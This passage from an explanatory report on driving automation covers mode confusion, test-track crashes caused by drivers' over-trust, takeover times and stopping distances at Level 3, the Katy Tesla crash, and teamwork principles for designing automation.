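| Driver starts hands-free driving at 75 mph | Hands-free | Hands-free |
| Driver presses the accelerator to overtake and reaches 79 mph | Hands-free | Hands-free |
| Car passes 80 mph | Hands-required | Hands-free |
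| 15 seconds pass without pressure on the wheel | Hands-required, with a visual alert | Hands-free, unless the driver notices the alert |

The two columns differ from the third row onwards. The instrument panel has a different icon for each mode, but a driver who is overtaking can miss the change of icon as easily as they could miss the grey steering-wheel symbol in the Volvo and Mercedes. The first alert that the driver's hands are off the wheel comes after 15 seconds, and at 80 mph the car covers a third of a mile in that time.

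The same car has another, more important limit. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles, meaning those its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this limit because sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for nothing endangers the traffic behind. Below 65 mph, the car may brake for a stopped vehicle if the sensor data indicate with enough confidence that it is a hazard. A driver who has seen it stop behind a queue from 50 mph therefore has good reason to expect, wrongly, that it will do the same from 70. The owner's manual warns that the system is not for avoiding collisions but does not mention the 65 mph limit, so even a driver who has studied it could make this mistake.

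### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which Volvo researchers tested whether clear instructions could prevent this kind of mistake. The 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes, and then the car ahead suddenly changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. In the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it.

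*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed those 76 drives in detail. The participants drove a Volvo XC90 near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h, while a safety driver in the back seat imitated the automation. Sixteen drivers had received written instructions and the other sixty classroom training. The researchers had told them to supervise continuously and to steer or brake whenever necessary. They had also given objects in the lane as an example of what the system could not handle. During the drive, anyone who looked away for too long got a reminder. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

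The obstacle, an inflatable car or a bag, first came into view over a crest about 11 seconds ahead. The lead car then hid it until about three seconds, or 60 metres, before impact. The Volvo did not brake or give any warning.

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Met the inflatable car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
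| Met the garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Everyone who crashed had reported high trust in the automation's ability to handle the situation, while the position of the hands and the type of obstacle made little difference. High-trust and low-trust drivers both showed surprise roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. The typical low-trust driver then began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, the car covers about 16 metres in those 0.8 seconds. Among those who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel, about half never steered and nobody braked.

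Afterwards, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. They saw the obstacle, so they had the feedback they needed, but they did not intervene because their mental model was that the car would deal with it. Like the three pilots who understood the automation but did not use that knowledge, they had the right information and did not act on it.

Pipkorn and colleagues asked about trust only after the obstacle, which weakens the evidence linking trust to the crashes. Someone who has just driven into a balloon may explain it by saying that they trusted the car. Drivers may also have been more willing to wait because they knew they were in an experiment and had researchers sitting behind them. High trust alone does not explain the crashes, since 25 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle.

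An experiment by Giulio Bianchi Piccinini and others avoids the problem of asking drivers afterwards. It compared drivers whose adaptive cruise control had failed without alerting them with drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic. When the car ahead braked, neither group's car slowed down by itself, but the adaptive cruise control users, who had reason to expect it to, braked later.

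Some of the delay may come from supervising the car instead of driving it, and not only from wrong expectations. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people responded to hazards later with Level 2 automation than when driving by hand, and most manual drivers acted before a hazard became urgent.

Victor and colleagues concluded that carmakers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead. Their reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. A carmaker that measured only where drivers looked and whether they held the wheel would have judged the reminders a success.

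### Predicting who would crash

In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) examined the full drives of 54 participants and found three patterns of behaviour before the obstacle that were associated with crashing: looking at the road ahead too little, keeping the gaze fixed on the centre of the road, and responding slowly to reminders.

Looking at the road too little and staring at it too steadily can both be signs of poor supervision. A driver who is actively supervising also checks mirrors, verges and other traffic, so an unusually steady gaze can mean that the driver has their eyes on the road but isn't searching it. Too little attention to the road was the most common pattern, and 70% of those who crashed showed it.

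An algorithm that combined the three patterns was very good at distinguishing drivers who crashed from those who did not. Tivesten and colleagues suggest running it in cars with eye-tracking cameras, so the car could limit the automation or switch it off when a driver seems disengaged. The algorithm would first need testing on many more people. Most journeys contain no sudden obstacle, so even an algorithm that rarely makes mistakes could interrupt many drivers who were in no danger.

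This also qualifies the conclusion that visual attention was not the problem. The drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle at the critical moment, but many had looked at the road less during the preceding half-hour. Their expectations and looking habits were probably related, but the experiments cannot show which came first.

### Trust matched to capability

Researchers usually describe such expectations using the account of trust in John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they could come to harm. They argued that trust should match what the automation can do, and called this match calibration. People who trust automation beyond its capability misuse it, as when a driver relies on a Level 2 system to avoid an obstacle. People who trust it too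 little lose its benefits, perhaps by turning off emergency braking that works well.

Lee and See added two requirements. Resolution means that trust should change by a suitable amount when capability changes, and specificity means that a person should trust particular functions at particular times, not only the system as a whole. A single level of trust in BlueCruise cannot be accurate in every case. A Mach-E driver may be right to rely on the lane centring but wrong to rely on the car to stop for a stationary vehicle, and the right level of trust in its adaptive cruise control changes at 65 mph.

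People are slow to learn the limits of reliable automation from experience. Suppose a system needs the driver to intervene once every 1,000 kilometres on average. A driver who uses it for 30 minutes at 70 km/h covers 35 kilometres and has about a 3% chance of seeing it fail. The other 97% of drivers see it work without fault, which seems to contradict the instructions. Bainbridge's irony applies here too, because better automation gives drivers even less evidence of where it fails.

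Lee and See also separated trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. A Virginia Tech study supports the distinction. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) had 96 people drive an Infiniti with Level 2 automation and gave each of them a dangerous surprise on a test track. Afterwards, the drivers kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel more than before, but their trust ratings, which were high throughout, did not change significantly. A carmaker that surveyed only customers' trust would have missed the change in behaviour.

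### What names and training teach people to expect

Most people hear about a driving system before they use one. Eric Teoh of the IIHS surveyed about 2,000 drivers on what they thought would be safe to do while using five Level 2 systems, giving them only the systems' names. With Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others, which included Cadillac's "Super Cruise" and Nissan's "ProPILOT Assist". Super Cruise was the one that allowed hands-free driving. But Autopilot was by far the most famous of the five, so news stories and videos may have shaped people's answers as much as the name did.

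Invented names remove that difficulty. In a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, 90 people learned about and tried the same partial automation, which was called "AutonoDrive" for one group and "DriveAssist" for the other. The AutonoDrive group expected more of it and were more willing to do other things while using it. However, their briefing stressed the system's benefits, while the DriveAssist briefing stressed its limits. The study therefore shows that a name and a briefing together can shift people's beliefs, but not how much the name contributes.

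Russell and colleagues provide the best evidence that such beliefs affect driving. They gave the Infiniti either strong or weak automatic steering, and separately gave people training that described it as more or less capable, so the training was wrong for half the combinations. On public roads, people whose training had raised their expectations took their hands off the wheel more often, whichever version of the steering they had.

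The training did not affect how quickly people responded to the surprises, in which the car left its lane or came upon a slow vehicle. Several drivers in every group let the adaptive cruise control handle the slow vehicle instead of braking. So a misleading description can make people supervise less closely, but this experiment gives no evidence that it makes them slower in an emergency. The surprises came in a single session of about four hours, and habits that take months to form might have a larger effect.

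Regulators can act against a product name without showing that it slows drivers' reactions. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's ruling that Tesla had misled customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla had by then added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". The added word correctly describes the driver's duty, but the rest of the name still suggests that the car needs no driver.

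### An overridden car in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed someone inside. The driver told police the self-driving software was on, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, confirms that he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised). But data from the car show that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The street had a 30 mph limit and ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right. The car went straight and hit the house at more than 70 mph.

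The automation can therefore be on while the driver controls the speed. In a criminal complaint quoted in Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home*, a sheriff's investigator said that pressing the accelerator gives the driver control of the speed while the software continues to steer and follow the route. Degani's cruise control could similarly be engaged but overridden, although it never controlled the steering.

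The same movement of the right foot has different results in the three cars.

| System | What pressing the accelerator does | What the automation still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Degani's cruise control | Overrides the set speed | Nothing, until the car slows to the set speed |
| BlueCruise in hands-free mode | Raises the speed, and past 80 mph changes the mode to hands-required | Steering |
| Full Self-Driving, in the investigator's account | Gives the driver control of the speed | Steering and route |

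Dividing control this way works when the driver wants to go slightly faster on an open road, but it works badly near a corner, because speed determines which turns are possible. Neither a driver nor software could steer a car round a corner with a radius of 15 metres at 70 mph. The turn would require a sideways force more than six times the car's weight, and ordinary tyres can provide a force about equal to its weight.

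Drivers can also take back control without meaning to. In interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a Tesla user said it was hard to move the wheel to prove their hands were on it without accidentally switching Autopilot off. A small force on the wheel confirms that the driver is there, and a slightly larger one ends the automatic steering.

Prosecutors in the Katy case have charged the driver with manslaughter and allege that he recklessly overrode the system. He told medical staff that he had put the car in self-driving mode and then "passed out". According to the complaint, hospital tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its findings in July 2026. Nobody can yet say whether this was a mode error, because investigators know from the data what the pedal did but have not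 established what the driver believed the car would do.

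## Taking back control

At Level 3, a driver may be reading a newspaper when the car issues a takeover request. The takeover time runs from that request until the driver starts to control the car. The time budget is how long the car would take, at its present speed, to reach the hazard or the end of the road it can handle. The driver has to take over early enough to have time left to brake or steer.

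### From the signal to steady driving

A takeover has seven steps. They overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while looking up.

| Step | What the driver does | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Hears, sees or feels the request | The clock starts here |
| Eyes | Looks up at the road | Time to the first look ahead |
| Hands and feet | Puts things down and reaches for the wheel and pedals | Time until the hands are on the wheel |
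| Understanding | Works out what the traffic is doing and what the problem is | Not directly, though mirror checks give a hint |
| Decision | Chooses to brake, steer or carry on | Not directly |
| Action | Brakes or steers | Takeover time ends here |
| Return to steady driving | Corrects until speed and lane position settle | Lane position, steering and acceleration afterwards |

Many experimenters stop timing a takeover when the steering wheel has turned two degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of its travel. Takeover time therefore includes understanding the situation and deciding what to do, but does not measure how well the driver did either. A driver who wrenches the wheel in fright gets a shorter time than one who checks the mirror first. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, warn that a short time can be a sign of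 danger, because people respond fastest when a crash is close.

Other experimenters stop timing when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Liang, Calvert and van Lint reject that measure in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026). They cite studies in which the time to get hands and feet ready hardly changed between situations, possibly because grabbing the wheel is close to a reflex. The time people then need before they act deliberately varies more.

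### How long drivers take

By 2017 researchers had mostly studied emergencies, in which drivers had a few seconds to respond. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) looked at routine handovers, such as leaving a motorway. Its 26 drivers sat in a simulator at 70 mph, either reading a newspaper or watching the system, and took over when asked, with no time pressure. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Reading made drivers slower and their times more varied. Eriksson and Stanton concluded that designers should provide for the whole range of drivers rather than the average one.

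Two years later, Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments with 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds overall. People took 0.87 seconds when they had to brake for a bright red stop sign, but 19.8 seconds when they saw a 60-second countdown, presumably because they had no reason to hurry. Takeover time therefore depends on how fast drivers want to respond as well as how fast they can.

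Many of the experiments compared two conditions directly, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of each.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s longer |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s longer |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s longer |
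| A visual task with nothing in the hands, instead of no task | 0.29 s longer |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s shorter |
| A sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 s shorter |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer experiments. The effect of a handheld device has better support, because it also appeared when Zhang and colleagues compared results across experiments. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices at all if they might have to take over urgently.

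Practice makes the published averages look better than they should. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, so many of the recorded takeovers were not a person's first. An owner whose car requests a takeover once a month probably performs more like a beginner.

Age had no consistent effect on how quickly drivers took over, even in experiments that compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may be more cautious and so take over sooner than they need to. Liang and colleagues list one experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds to take over and younger ones took 3.61, and another in which age made almost no difference.

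Zhang and colleagues also fitted a single equation to all 520 averages. It predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so each condition multiplies the predicted time by a fixed factor. For an urgent takeover with a sound, no traffic to consider and a visual task on a fixed screen, the prediction is 2.15 seconds. Holding the device multiplies this by 1.26, giving 2.71 seconds. Low urgency alone multiplies the original 2.15 seconds by 1.59, giving 3.43 seconds. Both together give about 4.3 seconds.

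Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found much the same spread. They argue that no fixed time budget can suit everyone. Too short a budget leads to harsh manoeuvres and crashes, while drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. They therefore hypothesise that performance rises and then falls as the budget grows, but they have not fitted this curve to data.

They also estimate how much time drivers need on top of the takeover itself. In ten experiments, researchers recommended a time budget that was on average 6.00 seconds longer than the takeover time, which averaged 2.65 seconds. But in eight of the ten, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the six-second difference may reflect which budgets researchers chose to test as much as what drivers need.

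### How much road a takeover needs

If the driver responds by braking to a stop, the distance the car needs after the request is

D = v(t + 0.2) + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the takeover time and a the deceleration. The 0.2 seconds allow for the brakes to build up pressure. The formula assumes that the car holds its speed until the driver brakes.

At 120 km/h, v is 33.3 metres per second. Liang and colleagues list an experiment at that speed with takeover times from 1.91 to 4.28 seconds, and these two times can represent a fast and a slow driver. Planning should also allow for slower drivers. In medium traffic, the younger drivers in the same experiment averaged 3.32 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.44, so someone two standard deviations slower than average would take 6.2 seconds. The table gives the distance each driver needs with hard braking on a dry road (8 m/s²) and with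 gentler braking (5 m/s²).

| Driver | Takeover time | Distance before the brakes take hold | Total, hard braking | Total, gentler braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.91 s | 70 m | 140 m | 181 m |
| Slow | 4.28 s | 149 m | 219 m | 260 m |
| Very slow | 6.2 s | 213 m | 283 m | 324 m |

Researchers have often used a time budget of seven seconds, during which a car at this speed travels 233 metres. The fast driver stops with plenty of room. The slow driver stops about 15 metres short of the hazard if they brake hard, but hits it at 59 km/h if they brake more gently. The very slow driver hits the hazard at about 101 km/h even when braking hard. Because this driver took over within the budget, they would still count as a success in a study of takeover time alone.

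Dividing the formula by the speed gives the budget in seconds:

T = t + 0.2 + v / (2a)

The last term grows with speed. With hard braking it is 2.1 seconds at 120 km/h and half that at 60 km/h, so a budget that is long enough in a traffic jam may be too short on an open motorway. Steering round the hazard can take less distance than stopping, but only if the next lane is free, which the driver needs time to check.

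### Why steering stays unsteady

After taking over from automation, a driver can have both hands on the wheel and still steer unsteadily. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured how long this lasts, using results from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway. The automation switched off either after six minutes or when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both cases, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in the lane, which is more than a kilometre at 70 mph. When the automation switched off because drivers were looking away, their gaze also kept wandering for about 40 seconds.

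One explanation for rough steering is that drivers have to relearn how strongly to steer. They have not felt how the car responds at its current speed, so their first corrections may be too strong or too late, and delay makes a steering loop less stable. Pipkorn (2020) discusses this idea in *The automation effect*, a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, but points to a simpler cause in many experiments. Drivers who have to put down a tablet and find the wheel are closer to the hazard when they start steering than drivers who were steering all along, so they have to steer harder.

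A short calculation shows how much harder. To move a car sideways by a distance y in a time T, the driver must push it sideways for half the time and check the movement for the other half. This takes a sideways acceleration of

a = 4y / T²

Moving three metres in three seconds requires an acceleration of 1.3 m/s², and doing it in half the time requires four times that acceleration. In a 2013 simulator study by Christian Gold and others, drivers who had five or seven seconds to respond produced accelerations two to three times as high as manual drivers did. By the same calculation, having 58% to 71% as much time for the manoeuvre as the manual drivers would produce that difference, even if their steering skill was unaffected.

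But lost time cannot explain the unsteady driving that Merat and colleagues found, because the drivers had no obstacle to avoid in the handovers analysed. Some of the unsteadiness must have come from the drivers' control or attention. It is less clear how much of it would appear in a real car, since a simulator does not reproduce everything a driver feels.

### With and without a request

Pipkorn's thesis reports two experiments on a test track. In the Volvo experiment, the car issued no takeover request, and 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle. In the other, 17 drivers could play a game on a tablet while the car drove itself. The car then issued a takeover request, and five or six seconds later the vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing a road-work zone marked with cones. All 17 drivers took over in time and none hit a cone. They drove through the zone much as they did after driving by hand,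 whether the automation had been on for a short time or for nearly 15 minutes.

The takeover request may not explain the difference in results, because the experiments differed in other ways. Drivers met the cones three times, so they knew what might be coming, and the cones were probably an easier hazard. *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) removed most of these differences by reusing the balloon car from the original experiment. Some drivers received a takeover request nine seconds before they would reach the car, and others 18 seconds before. Another group used adaptive cruise control but did their own steering, and received no request.

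| What the driver was doing | Hazard | Request | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising automation | Balloon car or garbage bag | None | 76 | 21 |
| Free to do other things | Road works | 5–6 s before the hazard came into view | 17 | 0 |
| Free to do other things | Balloon car | 9 s before reaching it | 17 | 0 |
| Free to do other things | Balloon car | 18 s before reaching it | 16 | 0 |
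| Steering, with adaptive cruise control | Balloon car | None | 15 | 0 |

If the 33 drivers who received a request for the balloon car had the same crash risk as the 76, the chance of seeing no crashes would have been less than one in 10,000. This is strong evidence that their risk was lower, but not that it was zero. Even with a 9% crash risk per driver, the chance of no crashes among 33 drivers would be about one in 20.

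The adaptive cruise control group managed even without a takeover request. They were already steering and knew that avoiding an obstacle was up to them. A request seems to help other drivers partly by giving them the same knowledge. Those drivers had to press two buttons for 0.6 seconds to switch the automation off, and a voice then told them to drive. By the time the obstacle appeared, nobody had reason to think the car would avoid it.

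The group with the early request had nine extra seconds, but took about as long as the other group to look up, put their hands on the wheel and switch the automation off. They also began to brake sooner, sometimes before they could see why they needed to. This seems to conflict with the finding that people take longer when they have more time. The extra time probably didn't slow people here because both groups saw the same six-second countdown, so the early request looked just as urgent.

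The experiment also relied on the researchers' knowledge of where the balloon car was, which a real car might lack. A real car would have had about two seconds to recognise the obstacle after it came into view and before the nine-second request was due. To issue the 18-second request, it would have needed information about the obstacle before it was visible, perhaps from a map or another vehicle.

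### Why Level 3 times do not fit Level 2

In Zhang and colleagues' equation, changing from Level 3 to Level 2 cuts the predicted takeover time from 2.15 to 1.62 seconds. The figure describes only drivers who did respond, so a carmaker can't take it as proof that Level 2 drivers, who are supposed to be watching the road, will respond in time.

When Level 2 automation fails to recognise an obstacle, it gives no warning, and some drivers, like many of those who crashed on the test track, never steer or brake. These drivers have no takeover time, so the average leaves them out. If 90 of 100 drivers respond in 1.6 seconds and the other ten do nothing and crash, the average takeover time is still 1.6 seconds. For Level 2, the proportion of drivers who fail to act is therefore more informative than the average takeover time of the rest.

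Figures from Level 2 drivers do not transfer well to Level 3 either. A Level 3 driver may have a phone in one hand and the seat pushed back, and needs time to prepare that an attentive Level 2 driver does not. A time budget based on people who were already watching the road would risk leaving that driver too little time to take over safely.

### When the driver does not respond

A Level 3 car must be able to handle a driver who does not take over when asked. UN Regulation 157 covers one Level 3 system, automated lane keeping. Pipkorn describes the 2020 draft, which was meant for low speeds. It required the car to request a takeover both for events it knew about in advance and for unplanned ones, such as road works. If the driver did not respond, the car had to wait at least ten seconds after the request and then begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop.

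Ten seconds would be enough for even the very slow driver in the stopping-distance table, though not for the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's newspaper readers. The rule also depends, as Pipkorn notes, on the car detecting a problem more than ten seconds ahead. That is 167 metres at 60 km/h and twice as far at 120 km/h. If a hazard appears closer than that, the car has to deal with it alone, at least at first.

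There is still little evidence from ordinary owners to compare with the experiments. DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company, said when presenting its 2024 road safety report that Level 3 models from several manufacturers were already on the roads. But such cars were still rare in early 2026. The research can't fill this gap yet, because only five of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined took place in a real car. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers in real vehicles, with average times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer. But those were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

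### Predicting whether a driver is ready

If drivers vary so much, a car might do better to estimate how long its driver will need at that moment and time its request to match. Liang and colleagues propose setting the time budget to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer for the manoeuvre and for errors in the prediction. The car could base its prediction on the surrounding traffic, whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, and where the driver is looking. Wearable sensors could add heart rate, but their readings get very noisy when people move. Liang and colleagues seem undecided about eye-tracking cameras. They describe visual attention as ready for use in cars, but in their table they rate the evidence for it as still emerging.

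Zhang and colleagues' equation gives an idea of how accurate such predictions can be. It accounts for urgency, the driver's task and the other conditions, but much of the variation remains unexplained. When it predicts an average response time of 2.15 seconds for a new experiment, there is about a two-in-three chance that the real average will fall between 1.4 and 3.3 seconds. A single response by one person is harder to predict than a group average. A car that monitors its driver has information that the equation lacks, but it also has to predict the slow responses that cause crashes, and these are rare in the data.

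Monitoring only the driver may also miss the most important influence on a takeover, the hazard ahead. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had people in a simulator take over as they approached either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle. The drivers were doing nothing else, holding a conversation or performing a memory task, while sensors recorded their heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the other tasks did. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, probably because a driver has to guess where a pedestrian will go. A camera pointed at the driver cannot detect the hazard, so the car would have to combine the camera's data with what its other sensors detect outside.

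Choosing a time budget from such predictions is harder still. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) tested budgets of four, eight and twelve seconds with 37 people in a simulator. They suggest longer budgets for harmless handovers in complex surroundings and shorter ones for hazards in simple surroundings. If "shorter" means four seconds, this advice would not suit a fast road. A car at 120 km/h travels 133 metres in four seconds, and even the fast driver in the stopping-distance table needs 140 metres to stop.

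Even with a good prediction, there may be too little time for the driver to take over. If the driver needs ten seconds and the sensors detect a hazard six seconds away, the car must brake on its own. It could avoid this by slowing down earlier, when it first finds that the driver is not ready.

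## What it takes for automation to work as a team member

A car that slows down because its driver is not ready to take over adjusts to the driver's limits, as people routinely do for one another. Teamwork researchers have tried to list these adjustments and work out which ones a machine could make. Norman's imagined first officer, who mentions that he keeps having to correct the controls, is an early example of this approach.

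### Joint activity

In 2004, Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich applied a theory of joint activity to automation. Joint activity is a set of actions by people coordinating with each other, as when a passenger reads out directions to a driver in an unfamiliar city.

The driver and passenger have agreed, probably without saying so, to reach the same address. Klein and colleagues call this agreement a Basic Compact. It commits each to the shared goal and to warning the other before dropping out, so a passenger who can no longer follow the map should tell the driver. They also have to be predictable. The driver can plan a lane change only if directions come early enough, and the passenger needs some idea of how this driver reacts to them. Each must be able to redirect the other, for example by saying "not this exit, the next one". Finally, they need common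 ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. For example, both must be able to see the same church for "turn left at the church" to work.

Team members have to keep maintaining their common ground. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large display visible to the whole staff. The brigade commander still telephoned one officer to check that he had noticed it, because the commander could not tell from the display whether the officer had seen the event. A dashboard has the same weakness, since lighting up an icon does not establish that the driver saw it.

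By the same standard, automatic steering that drops out with only a change of icon has left the joint activity without telling the driver.

### Ten challenges

Klein and colleagues turned these requirements into ten challenges for the designers of automation. To be a "team player", a machine should:

1. keep to a Basic Compact;
2. model what the other participants intend and how they are getting on;
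3. be predictable, and predict others;
4. accept direction;
5. make its status and intentions obvious;
6. interpret other participants' signals;
7. negotiate goals;
8. treat plans as provisional and open to joint revision;
9. help to manage attention;
10. keep down the cost of coordinating.

Predictability is hard to achieve because adaptable machines tend to be less predictable. Even a car that doesn't learn can behave differently because of things the driver has no reason to notice. Carsten and Martens describe a Level 2 car that takes a motorway curve well when a slower car ahead has brought its speed down, then fails in the same curve when the road is clear. The driver has seen it manage that curve and expects it to do so again. According to the National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making*, automation is also often brittle. Automated systems may stop working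 suddenly when the demands on them are greatest, whereas people's performance usually gets worse gradually, which gives colleagues time to help.

Interpreting signals is the challenge a car is worst equipped to meet. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, gives the example of a Level 3 car approaching unfamiliar roadworks. The car prompts the driver to pause a film and look ahead, and the driver glances up and replies "I'm ready". The glance could mean the driver understands the road layout or is just doing as asked, and the reply could express readiness or only confidence in the car. A human colleague might misread these signals too, but would have many more clues.

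Making the automation's status obvious can conflict with managing people's attention and limiting the effort of coordination. Every message takes time to read or hear, and a car at 110 km/h travels 61 metres in two seconds. Klein and colleagues thought the machine should take on most of this effort by adapting to people's needs, instead of requiring people to adapt to it.

### Two tests for a dashboard

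In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) reduced what automation needs to work as a team member to two requirements, observability and directability. Observability means that people can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, in relation to the state of the process. Directability means that they can easily redirect it when they see a need to.

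A passenger can test observability while someone else drives with the assistance on. After glancing at the dashboard for a second, the passenger can say whether the car is steering, whether it is controlling its speed, and what it will do if the car ahead moves out of the lane, then watch to see if those answers were right. For a harder test, the passenger can watch only the road and ask what would reveal that the automated steering had switched off. A symbol that only changes colour would not be enough.

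A more detailed display does not necessarily make a car a better team member. Carsten and Martens looked at a Tesla display that drew the lane markings and surrounding vehicles the car had detected. To learn about a danger from this display, the driver must compare it with the road and notice what is missing, which takes attention away from the road. They thought the display was better suited to building trust than to preparing a driver to step in. They also pointed out that a car can display the lane markings it has detected and still drive out of the lane.

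An evaluator can test directability by asking the driver how to make a small correction, such as giving a lorry a little more room, without switching anything off. The evaluator then counts the actions needed and checks which functions would still be on afterwards. If the driver's only choice is to switch the automation off, the driver cannot redirect it. The Tesla user who kept switching Autopilot off by moving the wheel had this problem. A steering wheel that lets the car and driver both apply force is one way to allow small corrections.

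Speech could be another way for drivers to work with the automation. In a simulator study by Wang and others, people pointed out a potentially dangerous vehicle by looking at it and saying "Watch out". A hidden experimenter then made the car slow down or change lane. The driver judged which vehicle might be dangerous and left the choice of manoeuvre to the car, which is much closer to how a passenger helps a driver.

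### Who can do, support or check each step

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers designers a method for deciding what to build. It is based on interdependence, the relationships that people and machines rely on to manage what each needs from the other. Some needs are hard, meaning the job cannot be done without help. A robot that can lift 50 pounds, for example, needs help with anything heavier. Others are soft, meaning help is optional but makes the work quicker or more reliable, as when one person tells another that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues think that good teams differ from great ones mainly in how they handle soft needs.

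Their interdependence analysis is a table in which the designer breaks the task into subtasks and lists the knowledge, skills and abilities each one requires. For every subtask, the designer rates whether each possible performer can do it reliably, do it less than perfectly, contribute but not do it alone, or not do it at all. The designer also rates what the other team members could add: nothing, necessary help, better reliability or better efficiency. From the combinations, the designer can see where the design needs support and work out who must be able to observe, predict or direct what.

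Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a slow connection. One task was to pick up a hose. The team first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. The table showed that this kept failing because the robot could not check its own grasp and the recording left no point at which the operator could check it. The team then let the operator step through the recorded actions and change, repeat or skip any of them.

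In the five hose runs of the contest, the robot used about 50 such scripts. Only half ran without the operator intervening, and eight failed, but the operator recovered from all eight. The team had also kept a crude way of moving each arm joint separately. It accounted for 1% of arm commands, but three of the five runs would have failed without it.

The team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This result is encouraging, but it cannot show how much the method contributed, because the 26 teams differed in their software, funding and operators. The hose runs are better evidence because particular recoveries can be traced to options the designers had kept open. However, the operators had up to 30 minutes for each run, whereas a driver may have only a few seconds.

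### A lane change with a car coming up behind

Consider an imaginary car that can change lanes by itself and is stuck behind a lorry at 90 km/h. Its rear sensors reach 60 metres. Another car is approaching from behind in the lane it wants to enter. If the closing speed is c, the distance d and the other driver's reaction time t, that driver must brake at

a = c² / (2(d − ct))

to avoid running into the back of the car that has moved over. With a reaction time of one second and a distance of 60 metres, the result depends heavily on speed.

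| Speed of the approaching car | Time until it closes the gap | Braking it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 5.4 s | 1.3 m/s² |
| 170 km/h | 2.7 s | 6.5 m/s² |

The driver of the slower car barely has to brake, while the driver of the faster one must brake hard. If the lane change takes five seconds, the sensors could also detect nothing in the lane at the start and pick up the faster car only when the lane change is well under way. An interdependence analysis for this imaginary car might look like this.

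| Subtask | Can the car do it? | Can the driver do it? | What the interface should provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to overtake | Usually, but it may not know that the driver wants the next exit | Yes | An announcement of the plan and a way to refuse it |
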